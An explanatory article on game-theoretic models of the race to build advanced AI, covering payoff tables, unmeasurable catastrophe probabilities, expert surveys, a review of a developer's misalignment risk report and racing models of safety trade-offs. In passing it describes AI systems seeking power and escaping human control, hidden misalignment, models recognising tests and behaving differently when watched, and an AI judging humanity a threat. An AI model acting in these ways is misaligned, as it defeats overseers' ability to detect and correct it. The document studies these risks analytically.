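# Game-theoretic models of risk from advanced AI when key quantities cannot be measured

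## What a game-theoretic model of AI risk contains

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which one party's best choice depends on what others choose. Researchers have recently applied it to the development of advanced artificial intelligence, where companies and governments compete to be first although many of the people involved think the technology could go catastrophically wrong. A model of that contest lists the players, the choices open to each, and how good or bad every combination of choices would be for each player. The modeller then works out which combinations are stable, meaning that no player would want to change their choice alone.

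Nuclear strategy is the precedent for these models. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the puzzle now known as the prisoner's dilemma. They did this work at RAND, an American research organisation interested in game theory for its possible uses in nuclear planning (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Prisoner's Dilemma*). The economist Thomas Schelling turned to the arms race a few years later. He held that a strategist could make considerable progress just by drawing a table of both sides' options and going through the outcomes one at a time. According to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2005), doing this also reminds the strategist that the opponent has a decision to make.

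Deterrence works only if a country can still retaliate after an attack. This leads to the surprising conclusion that a government that wants to prevent war should put its missiles in silos rather than shield its cities (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory*, 2005). The argument requires only the assumption that retaliation would harm an attacker more than the attack could benefit it, not an exact figure for how bad a nuclear war would be.

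RAND has since applied the same method to AI. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries deciding how fast to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China. Root explicitly draws the nuclear parallel and describes the risks of AGI as "not-yet-quantified".

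### The basic terms

A *player* is anyone who has a choice to make and whose best choice depends on what others do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of a fugitive who must cross a river by one of three bridges while an armed pursuer waits at the far end of one of them. The fugitive and the pursuer are both players, but the rocks that sometimes fall on the second bridge are not, because they fall regardless of where anyone plans to cross.

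A *strategy* is a complete plan for playing the game. The fugitive's strategy is a choice of bridge, whereas a chess strategy must include a reply to every move the opponent might make. A *payoff* is a number for how good an outcome is for a player. The fugitive's payoff is 1 if he crosses alive and 0 if he does not.

When payoffs only rank outcomes, 3, 2 and 1 carry the same information as 7,326, 12.6 and −1,000,000. When outcomes depend on chance, the sizes of the payoffs matter too, because a player has to weigh how good each outcome is against how likely it is. The *expected utility* of a choice is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose falling rocks kill one person in ten on the second bridge, and cobras kill one in five on the third. If the pursuer is waiting elsewhere, the rocky bridge has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and the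 cobra bridge has one of 0.8.

A *best response* is the strategy with the highest expected utility given what the others are doing. The fugitive's best response is to cross the rocky bridge if the pursuer is at the first bridge, which is otherwise safe, and to cross the first bridge if she is at the rocky one. A *dominant strategy* is a best response to everything the others might do. The fugitive has none, but each prisoner in the prisoner's dilemma does. A prosecutor holds two prisoners in separate cells and offers each a deal that makes confessing the better choice whether the other confesses or stays silent.

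A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives the example of two countries that claim the same territory and can each mobilise an army or hold back. If both mobilise, war is likely, and both rank war last. In one equilibrium, the first country mobilises and gets the territory, while the second holds back because mobilising too would leave it worse off. In another, the roles are reversed. A game can therefore have several equilibria, and an equilibrium need not be fair.

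The last term is *common knowledge*. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student arrives at a class knowing that the instructor will be late, but each may think that nobody else knows. When one student says aloud that the instructor will be late, the fact becomes common knowledge, although nobody has learned anything new about the instructor. Game theorists usually assume that the players' options, payoffs and rationality are common knowledge, which is a strong assumption for rival governments.

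### The running example: build or pause

Later sections return to an example from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay that a philosophy teacher posted on the discussion forum LessWrong in 2026. The essay argues against the common view that everyone building advanced AI must continue because anyone who stops will lose to those who don't.

Two players, who might be countries or companies, each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to build the most advanced AI or to pause. Three quantities settle the payoffs. The first, q, is the probability that building ends in catastrophe for everyone. W is the value to a player of winning the race safely, and the loser loses the same amount. D is the loss that each player suffers in a catastrophe, on the same scale as W. (The essay writes the catastrophe as a negative payoff; here D is a positive number that the player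 loses.)

If both pause, nothing happens, and each gets 0.

A player who builds alone is certain to be first. The system stays under control with probability 1 − q, in which case the builder gains W. Otherwise the builder loses D, so the expected payoff is (1 − q)W − qD.

If one player pauses while the other builds, the builder wins with probability 1 − q, and the pauser loses W. With probability q the catastrophe occurs and the pauser loses D, just as the builder does, so pausing alone gives no protection against it. The pauser's payoff is −(1 − q)W − qD.

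If both players build, each is equally likely to finish first, and only the winner's system matters. If that system is safe, a player is as likely to gain W as to lose it, so the expected payoff in that case is zero. Each player's overall expected payoff is therefore −qD.

Now put in some numbers: W = 1, D = 9 and q = 0.05.

| What a player does | Formula | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses, and the other pauses | 0 | 0 |
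| Builds, and the other pauses | (1 − q)W − qD | 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5 |
| Pauses, and the other builds | −(1 − q)W − qD | −0.95 − 0.45 = −1.4 |
| Builds, and the other builds | −qD | −0.45 |

Setting D at nine times W means that a player is indifferent between a pause by both sides and a gamble with a 90% chance of winning and a 10% chance of catastrophe. With these stakes, q = 10% is also the point at which the game changes from one type to another. In the usual layout, one player picks a row and the other a column, and each cell gives the row player's payoff first.

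| | Pause | Build |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0, 0 | −1.4, 0.5 |
| **Build** | 0.5, −1.4 | −0.45, −0.45 |

If the column player pauses, the row player gets 0.5 by building and 0 by pausing. If the column player builds, the row player gets −0.45 by building and −1.4 by pausing. Building is therefore dominant for the row player, and the same holds for the column player. Both build and get −0.45 each, although both would have got 0 if they had paused. They accept a one-in-twenty chance of catastrophe to compete for a prize whose gains and losses cancel out on average.

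This is a *prisoner's dilemma*: each player does better by racing whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. In general, a two-player game in which both players face the same payoffs is a prisoner's dilemma when racing against a restrained opponent has the highest payoff, followed by mutual restraint, mutual racing, and restraint against a racing opponent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that each player needs to know only their own payoffs, because a dominant strategy is best whatever the opponent thinks or does. Assurances of goodwill don't help either, since a player who fully believed the other would show restraint would still race.

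### Two games in which restraint can last

In a *coordination game*, which many authors call a stag hunt or a trust dilemma, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, and restraint is better for both players. Schelling was interested in wars that start from distrust alone, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences illustrates the idea with these payoffs:

| | Peace | War |
|---|---|---|
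| **Peace** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **War** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Peace is the best response to a peaceful opponent, with a payoff of 4 rather than 3, and war is the best response to a warlike one, with a payoff of 2 rather than 0. A player's best choice therefore depends on what it believes the other will do. Peace has the higher expected payoff only if the player thinks the other will choose peace with a probability above two thirds. At even odds, the expected payoff is 2 for peace and 2.5 for war, so a player with no idea what to expect might well choose war, even though both sides would prefer mutual peace.

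Schelling thought that rational players with no doubts about each other would probably settle on peace, though not all game theorists agree. He also thought that a little nervousness could undo that peace. In his example, a householder goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot for fear that the other is about to. Common knowledge, inspections and anything else that lets each side check on the other matter far more in this game than in the prisoner's dilemma.

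In a *harmony game*, restraint is best whatever the other player does. Abraham and colleagues call a similar game a "Pareto-optimal game", in which mutual restraint is the only equilibrium and also the best outcome for both players. The build-or-pause game comes close to this only when q = 1, meaning that anyone who builds destroys everyone. Even then, a player whose opponent builds gains nothing by pausing, because the catastrophe happens either way.

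Harmony arises more readily without the assumption that only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe. A reply to readers of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that the result changes if the loser's system can cause one too. For example, suppose W = 1 and D = 9 as before, q rises to 0.2, and each system fails independently with probability q when both players build. The chance that at least one fails is then 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36, so each player's expected loss from catastrophe is 0.36 × 9 = 3.24.

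| | Pause | Build |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0, 0 | −2.6, −1 |
| **Build** | −1, −2.6 | −3.24, −3.24 |

Pausing is now better than building whether the rival pauses or builds. If the rival builds, a player still does better to pause, because building too would add a second source of danger. Under the original assumption, each player would have lost only 1.8 if both built, less than the 2.6 that a lone pauser loses, and the game would have been a coordination game.

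### Parameters and structure

In the last example, raising q from 0.05 to 0.2 changed a *parameter*, a quantity that the modeller takes as given. The example also changed the model's *structure* by letting the loser's system cause a catastrophe. Structure is everything in a model except its parameter values: who the players are, what they can do, in what order, and what depends on what. Some changes of structure have effects that no adjustment of the parameters can reproduce. In the original game, building is always the best response to a builder as long as winning is worth something and q is below 1, so no choice of numbers would have produced a harmony game.

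The structure of the running example rests on several disputable assumptions about the world that are easy to overlook. There are exactly two players, who move once and at the same time. If both pause, the pause lasts and neither loses anything by it. The chance of catastrophe is the same whether a builder is racing a rival or can take as long as it likes, and both players agree on what that chance is.

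Abraham and colleagues at RAND instead assume that one of the two countries is certain to develop AGI. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk, and if either accelerates, both bear a shared loss. Neither can pause, so this game would differ from the previous one even if both used the same numbers. Abraham and colleagues also list changes that could alter the players' strategies, such as having the countries move in turn, including more than two players, or making the danger grow when both accelerate. Root made changes of this sort one at a time. Adding destabilising "wonder weapons", repeated play and the option of a pre-emptive strike each made the rivalry worse, while adding existential and systemic risks that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation.

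The line between parameters and structure is not always sharp, since a modeller can turn a parameter into structure by fixing its value. The running example does this by setting the loser's loss equal to W. Suppose instead that the loser loses only 0.2 while the winner still gains 1, and that q is 0.01. Each player then gets about 0.31 if both build and 0 if both pause. Game theorists call this *deadlock*. Both sides would rather race than stop, so there is no dilemma to solve. Someone who thinks life under a rival's AI would be tolerable may believe this is the real situation, but could not express that belief with q, W and D alone.

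Doubts about a parameter are in one way easier to handle than doubts about structure, because a modeller can try a range of values and see where the result changes. But q is the probability of something that has never happened, and setting W and D means putting winning the technology race and losing everything on the same scale. If the players and the experts who advise them cannot agree on any of the three, it is unclear what anyone can conclude from the game.

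## Why the key quantities have no agreed values

The build-or-pause game requires values for q, the chance that building ends in catastrophe, and for W and D, what a player can win or lose. Estimates of the chance of catastrophe range from far below 1% to above 10%, and there is no accepted method for working out W or D. Writers on this problem still use the distinction between *risk* and *uncertainty* drawn by the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes. A gambler at a roulette table faces risk because the odds can be calculated. Someone faces uncertainty if they cannot find out the odds or if the event has no definite odds. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, points out that uncertainty is also dangerous, although it never appears in the model.

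### Five obstacles to measurement

An insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident by counting accidents among similar drivers, a group that statisticians call a *reference class*. Human extinction caused by AI has no past cases to count. Forecasters have tried substitutes, such as the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object that none of these bears on whether anyone can build a superintelligent system or would lose control of it. They accept that an unprecedented event can still have a calculable probability. No asteroid has ended civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts, from which they can extrapolate to large ones.

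The list of possible outcomes may also be incomplete, a problem known as *state-space uncertainty*. A regulator checking whether a new drug damages the liver knows what liver damage looks like and only has to find out how often the drug causes it. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that many of the harms from the most advanced AI may be ones nobody has thought of. Even a familiar worry, such as AI helping someone to make a biological weapon, leaves open what the weapon would be and how anyone would use it. Because probabilities have to add up to 100%, an analyst who leaves an outcome off the list assigns its probability to the others.

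Players can also be unsure what their own choices would lead to. Grossi calls this *option uncertainty* and gives the example of a ban on research into extremely powerful AI. Funding dries up, but a powerful system eventually arrives anyway, mostly by improving itself. By then the methods for supervising it are out of date, and the danger is greater than without the ban. A pause could instead give safety researchers time to catch up. In the running example, a mutual pause has a payoff of exactly zero, which amounts to assuming that neither happens.

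Measuring the ratio of D to W also requires putting different losses on one scale. Someone would have to decide how much technological leadership is worth one human life, and how many lives to count as lost in a catastrophe. Some people count only those alive at the time. Others add everyone who might ever have been born, which makes the loss vastly larger. The choice changes when a player should build. If D is nine times W, a player whose rival pauses does better to build as long as q is below 10%. If D is ninety-nine times W, q must be below 1%.

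Finally, an estimate can change the quantity it estimates, which Grossi calls *reflexivity*. Nuclear accidents made people more aware of the danger of reactors, and research slowed. Grossi suggests that safer designs therefore came too slowly and that countries kept using older, less safe ones. In the AI version, a powerful system learns from historical records that humanity tried to prevent its existence, and concludes that humanity is a threat. A more ordinary example would be a government that believes a low risk estimate and drops the precautions that made it low.

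### The numbers in use

Many of the figures people quote come from surveys. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Among respondents asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, the median answer was 5%. Other respondents were asked for the chance that human inability to control AI would cause the same outcome, and their median answer was 10%. The second question covers a special case of the first, which cannot be more likely, so the answers depended partly on the wording.

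In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with training and skill in forecasting, tried to persuade one another. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on a graph. Few participants changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go beyond AI.

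In 2021, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith broke the catastrophe into six steps and estimated the chance of each, assuming all the earlier ones had happened. Multiplying these *conditional probabilities* gives the chance of all six steps happening.

| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can afford to build AI systems that plan and act strategically | 65% | 65% |
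| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power are much harder to build than attractive ones that will | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost control | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith later raised the total to around 10%. A chain like this is useful because critics can say exactly where they disagree. Someone who accepts every estimate except the third, and puts that one at 80%, also gets a total of 10%.

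None of these figures is an estimate of q, which is conditional on somebody building the most advanced AI. The survey and tournament figures also cover futures in which nobody builds it. Assuming Carlsmith's first step has already happened raises his 5.1% estimate to about 8%.

The risk from AI is hard to estimate separately from the precautions people take, because it is hard to say what "no precautions" would mean. An astronomer can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike by ignoring anything people might do to deflect the asteroid. A reader who commented on the essay by Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that this doesn't work for AI, because there would be no AI without human activity. Even without concern about risk, companies would try to make their systems controllable, because customers want products that follow instructions.

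### Four layers of safety

In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne describe four ways humanity might survive advanced AI. Scientific obstacles might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. If they don't, humanity might ban research into such AI. If there is no effective ban, the systems might have goals that do not lead them to destroy humanity. If their goals are dangerous, people might reliably detect and disable the systems. Safety engineers call this a Swiss cheese model. Each layer has holes, and an accident happens only when something passes through a hole in every layer.

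The chance of catastrophe is therefore the chance that the first layer fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. Someone who knows nothing about any of the four layers might give each a 50% chance of failing, following the *principle of indifference*, which treats possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to favour any of them. The chance of catastrophe would then be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%.

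Grossi tested how well that figure holds up when the person using the model still knows nothing but divides the possibilities more finely. The best way to supervise a powerful AI may be to use other AI, which works only if the other AI has safe goals. Grossi therefore divides oversight into methods that depend on such AI and methods that do not, and treats the two as equally likely. If the systems' goals are dangerous, the methods that depend on AI are useless, so the chance that oversight fails rises from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe becomes 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or 9.375%, which is 50% higher than before (Grossi calls it roughly a 33% increase). Adding methods of oversight that depend on a successful ban brings the figure to 10.4%.

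Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne estimate each layer on the assumption that the earlier ones have already failed. Their 50% for oversight therefore applies to a world in which the systems have dangerous goals, and Grossi lowers it for a reason it should already include. This is a good reply to Grossi, but it doesn't justify the 6.25% figure, because a person with no information can reach 50% or 25% depending on how they divide up the possibilities, and the principle of indifference doesn't settle which division is right.

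Larger changes in the estimate come from outcomes missing from the list. Cappelen and his co-authors suggest adding a layer for other ways of surviving that nobody has thought of. If this layer has a 50% chance of failing, it halves the chance of catastrophe to 3.125%. If it instead contains four separate survival stories, each with a 50% chance of failing, the chance of catastrophe falls to 0.39%. Grossi concludes that there is no sensible basis for giving the extra layer a number, or even a range, and so probably none for the overall chance of catastrophe either.

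A modeller who allows for unknown ways of surviving should also allow for catastrophes that bypass all four layers, such as one caused by AI that never becomes extremely powerful. If the modeller assigns that possibility 50% too, for the same lack of evidence, the original 6.25% becomes 53%. The four-layer model is still useful for arguing about which protections depend on which others, but modellers can't use it to estimate q without evidence about the layers.

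### What to do with very different estimates

People who accept Carlsmith's steps may disagree about every probability in the chain. For an essay contest in 2022, a health economist asked 42 readers of online AI risk forums for the probability of each step in a version of the chain, to estimate how likely an out-of-control AI was to disempower humanity permanently. Treating the average answers as certain gave 18.7%. The economist then ran 5,000 simulations, each of which picked a random respondent's answer for every step and multiplied the answers together. This gave a headline estimate of 1.6%. About half of the simulations gave a result below 3%, while around one in twenty gave 50% or more.

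The results are low because the probabilities of the steps are multiplied together. Six steps at 60% each give 4.7%. Lowering one step to 10% cuts the total to 0.8%, while raising one to 100% increases it only to 7.8%. No single high answer can offset a very low one, and when people's answers differ by a factor of ten or more, most random combinations include at least one low answer. The economist argued that averages are therefore misleading, and that people who think of the risk as middling overlook how likely it is to be small.

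The 1.6% is a *geometric mean of odds*, calculated by multiplying the odds from all 5,000 simulations, taking the 5,000th root and converting the result back into a probability. Very small figures have much more influence on this mean than on the ordinary average, which was about 9.6% for the same simulations.

For a player in the running example, the ordinary average is the right one to use. Suppose q is equally likely to be 1% or 19%. The expected loss from catastrophe is half of 0.01 × D plus half of 0.19 × D, which is 0.1 × D, the same as if q were 10%. The spread matters only if the player can learn more before choosing. The economist's practical advice that funders should spend much more on finding out whether the world is high-risk or low-risk fits that case well.

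A more serious problem is that the simulations treat a respondent's answers as unrelated to each other. If one adviser gives each of the six steps 20% and another gives each 90%, multiplying each adviser's answers together gives totals of 0.006% and 53%, which average 27%. Choosing between the advisers at random for each step instead gives an average total of only 2.8%, because the mixing creates a moderate position that neither adviser holds. In reply to this objection, the economist multiplied each respondent's own six answers together. This raised the ordinary average from 9.6% to 17.3%, but the geometric mean only from 1.6% to 2.3%. So the survey gives no single figure for q, even if all 42 respondents are well informed and the six steps are the right ones.

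### Whether governments should use the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think that governments should not base policy on any estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe. A government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation, which requires a probability that somebody can justify. Forecasters can justify a probability by counting past cases or by deriving it from a theory that both sides trust, but they can do neither for AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the resulting estimates as "feelings dressed up as numbers" because they rest on personal judgment.

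Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a forecaster's record, the usual evidence of good judgment, helps in assessing their forecasts of AI risk. Skill at predicting elections may not carry over to AI, and a record may not reveal that someone exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything. One always reports it. The other reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, and so overstates a one-in-a-million danger ten thousand times. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only one question in a hundred, and then only slightly. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that giving the first forecaster a 95% chance of the better score would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and a trillion under the Brier score, the two usual ways of scoring such forecasts.

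These totals are so large because the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answer the same questions, a judge can ignore those on which they agree and needs only about a thousand of the rest to detect exaggeration. This works in fields with plenty of rare events to check. It helps little with AI, because someone who judges rare floods or bankruptcies well may know nothing about superintelligence. The lack of a reference class is the stronger part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case.

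*Bayesians*, who treat a probability as a degree of belief that guides action, take the opposing view. They argue that decisions imply probabilities even when nobody states them. A government that allows AI development to continue is acting as if the danger were too small to justify stopping it, and on this view it should say how small so that others can object. The blogger Scott Alexander has defended giving probabilities to one-off events. Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree, but they object to these particular forecasts and their use in policy.

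The running example shows that, contrary to the Bayesian argument, not every choice implies a probability. A player whose rival pauses does better to build when q is below W/(W + D). If that player builds, an observer learns only that the player puts q below this level, and can't work out the level without knowing how the player compares D with W. If the rival is building, the observer learns nothing about q, because building is then the better choice at any q below 1. A company that races may think the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% or 50%. The advice to state one's beliefs openly is still sound, but they can be stated as a range, or with one of the more elaborate schemes that measure belief and plausibility separately, instead of as a single number.

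Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably make catastrophe more likely. A reader who commented on their essay asked how they could know this if the forecasts are so poor. They also recommend policies that would do good even if the risk is negligible, and the same reader asked whether policies shouldn't also have to do good if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict other people's freedom. That is a respectable political principle for choosing between the two sides when the evidence is inconclusive, but it is not evidence that the risk is low.

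How much the unreliability matters depends on the ratio of D to W. When D is nine times W, the threshold is 10%. The AI experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% are both below it, so a player whose rival pauses would build whichever estimate it used. When D is ninety-nine times W, the threshold falls to 1%, and the same player would build only if it used the superforecasters' estimate.

### Pricing imagined catastrophes

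Carpenter and colleagues want to make the estimates better founded. One team would write detailed accounts of hypothetical catastrophes, and insurance underwriters would independently estimate how likely each one is and what it would cost. The two groups would repeat the exercise regularly, and decision-makers would get a summary of the results.

The total loss is calculated with a standard insurance model, which adds up the losses from however many catastrophes occur. If a type of catastrophe happens on average once in fifty years and costs $100 billion each time, the expected loss is $2 billion a year. An analyst who looks only at history would put the loss from anything that hasn't happened yet at zero. Carpenter and colleagues expect the written scenarios to correct that error. They also expect them to restrain overreaction, because a vaguely feared catastrophe may look much less likely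 once someone has to spell out every step leading to it.

American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. In 2024 a federal programme asked them to assume that a car bomb had spread radioactive caesium over Atlanta, and to estimate their losses on property, interrupted business and injured workers. As Carpenter and colleagues quote the request, the programme specified the size of the bomb and the direction of the wind, but did not ask insurers how likely such an attack was. The precedent therefore supports estimating something like D, for damage that insurers know how to price, but gives much less support for estimating q. Carpenter and colleagues accept that their method cannot remove the deepest uncertainty.

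### A low risk that the evidence could not establish

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, rates its main claims about misalignment in words. A model is *misaligned* if it has goals or tendencies its developers did not intend. Anthropic judges it "very unlikely" that its models have a severe and pervasive form of misalignment that nobody has noticed. It gives four lines of support, each of which alone makes this only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate reassurances can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't share a weakness. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and this could be a shared weakness.

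Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, examined this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment had been low in July. They thought so mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, rather than because they had confidence in Anthropic's safeguards or training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

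Doubt about whether an assessment would detect a real danger removes most of the value of a reassuring result. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and an assessment then reports that it is low. If such assessments report "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is high, the 10% should fall only to 8.6%. If they reported "low" just 10% of the time when the risk was high, it should fall to about 1.2%. The size of the update therefore depends on how often the method misses a real danger, and for catastrophic misalignment nobody has the past cases needed to estimate that rate.

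Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the company's internal version of the report. More access did not settle the question when METR reviewed a different risk, that AI could speed up AI research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered an earlier report from February, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. For the August report, Anthropic gave METR extensive private data, and the reviewers now agreed that the risk had been low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

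Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, in order to keep it from competitors. Much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were still significantly uncertain. In a game-theoretic model, this means that one player has evidence about q that its rivals lack but is unsure how to interpret it.

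### Perplexity as a substitute

If companies can't agree on the chance of catastrophe, they might agree on a limit to something they can measure. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed using *perplexity*, a score for how badly a model predicts text. The score falls as the model gives higher probabilities to the text that actually comes next. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would promise not to pass a limit until they understood their models' behaviour well enough and had better tools for monitoring it. Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

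Unlike q, perplexity has a definition, a measurement procedure and a published record. OpenAI published scores for 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. An improvement of 0.1 would have taken about four and a half years at the old rate and takes less than eight months at the new one. If companies had agreed on a perplexity limit in 2025, they could have reached it years earlier than they expected.

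Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing his own company's curve, but he raised three objections in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). First, the score covers only *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns skills such as solving scientific problems and writing code, so it misses much of what makes a model capable. Second, the score is easy to game. Third, a limit on it would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning. The last objection is another example of reflexivity, because a falling score may have been a good guide to capability while nothing depended on it, but could become a poor one as soon as companies have a reason to keep it high.

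In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes other things to track and reports how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These measures are closer to what people fear, but like perplexity they have no known relation to the chance of catastrophe. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be. Whoever sets it will have to judge how dangerous a model at that level is, and companies that disagree about q are likely to disagree about that too.

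## What can be concluded from directions of effect alone

A model can be informative even if nobody knows the values of its parameters. In the build-or-pause game, a player whose rival pauses does better by building when q is below W/(W + D). People may never agree on D, but a larger D always lowers that threshold. Economists use the term *comparative statics* for studying which way a model's result moves when one parameter rises or falls. This is useful to a government that cannot measure the danger but wants to know whether a change it could make, for example making a rivalry less bitter, would help.

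In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) drew several conclusions of this kind about AI, and later models have built on their model. In it, competitors set the chance of catastrophe by deciding how much safety to give up for speed, whereas the running example treats that chance as fixed.

### A race in which safety costs speed

In this model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number, with every value from 0 to µ equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability equal to the winner's s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. The losers' safety levels don't affect this probability.

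Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. In the running example, with W = 1 and D = 9, winning, losing and catastrophe are worth 1, −1 and −9. Losing is eight tenths of the way from catastrophe to winning, so e is 0.2.

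Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Since the teams are all in the same position, they choose the same s in equilibrium, and each wins with probability 1/n.

If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, because it overtakes rivals that would have beaten it by less than ε, and such narrow defeats are rarer when capabilities vary more widely. Winning is worth s and letting a rival win is worth (1 − e)s, a difference of e × s, so the expected gain is ε × e × s/µ. But if the team would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n, lowering its safety only reduces its chance of success by ε, so the expected loss is ε/n.

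In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal, since otherwise the team would want to change its safety level. Setting e × s/µ equal to 1/n gives s = µ/(en). If µ is at least en, the formula gives 1 or more, and every team takes full precautions. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en).

If each team knows its own capability x but not the others', it chooses a safety level of s = x/(e(n − 1) + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. A capable team will probably win anyway, so cutting safety mostly makes its own victory more dangerous. A weak team has less to lose, so it chooses less safety. The most capable team still wins, because safety rises more slowly than capability. The risk of disaster is therefore high only if every team is weak.

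If everyone knows everything, the outcome depends on the leader's advantage over the runner-up, Δ. When the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can draw level only by choosing s − Δ. It would get s − Δ by winning and (1 − e)s by letting the leader win, so the runner-up gains nothing by challenging as long as s is no more than Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses Δ/e, or full safety if Δ/e is above 1. With e = 0.5, a leader who is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.4, and one who is barely ahead takes almost no precautions.

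Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the overall risk. In the table, k stands for e(n − 1) + 1.

| What teams know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Risk at low µ | Risk at high µ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en), if µ < en | 0 |
| Their own capability | x/k | 1 − nµ/((n + 1)k), if µ < k | kⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e | 1 − µ/((n + 1)e), if µ < e | 1 − µ/((n + 1)e) + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/((n + 1)eµⁿ) |

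### Conclusions that hold and conclusions that reverse

Raising µ never increases risk, and raising e never reduces it, regardless of how many teams there are or what they know. A larger µ spreads the teams out, so a team that cuts safety overtakes fewer rivals, and a smaller e gives teams less reason to overtake. Risk is also never higher when teams know nothing than when they have either kind of knowledge. Armstrong and colleagues call this an *information hazard*, Bostrom's term for a risk that comes from spreading true information.

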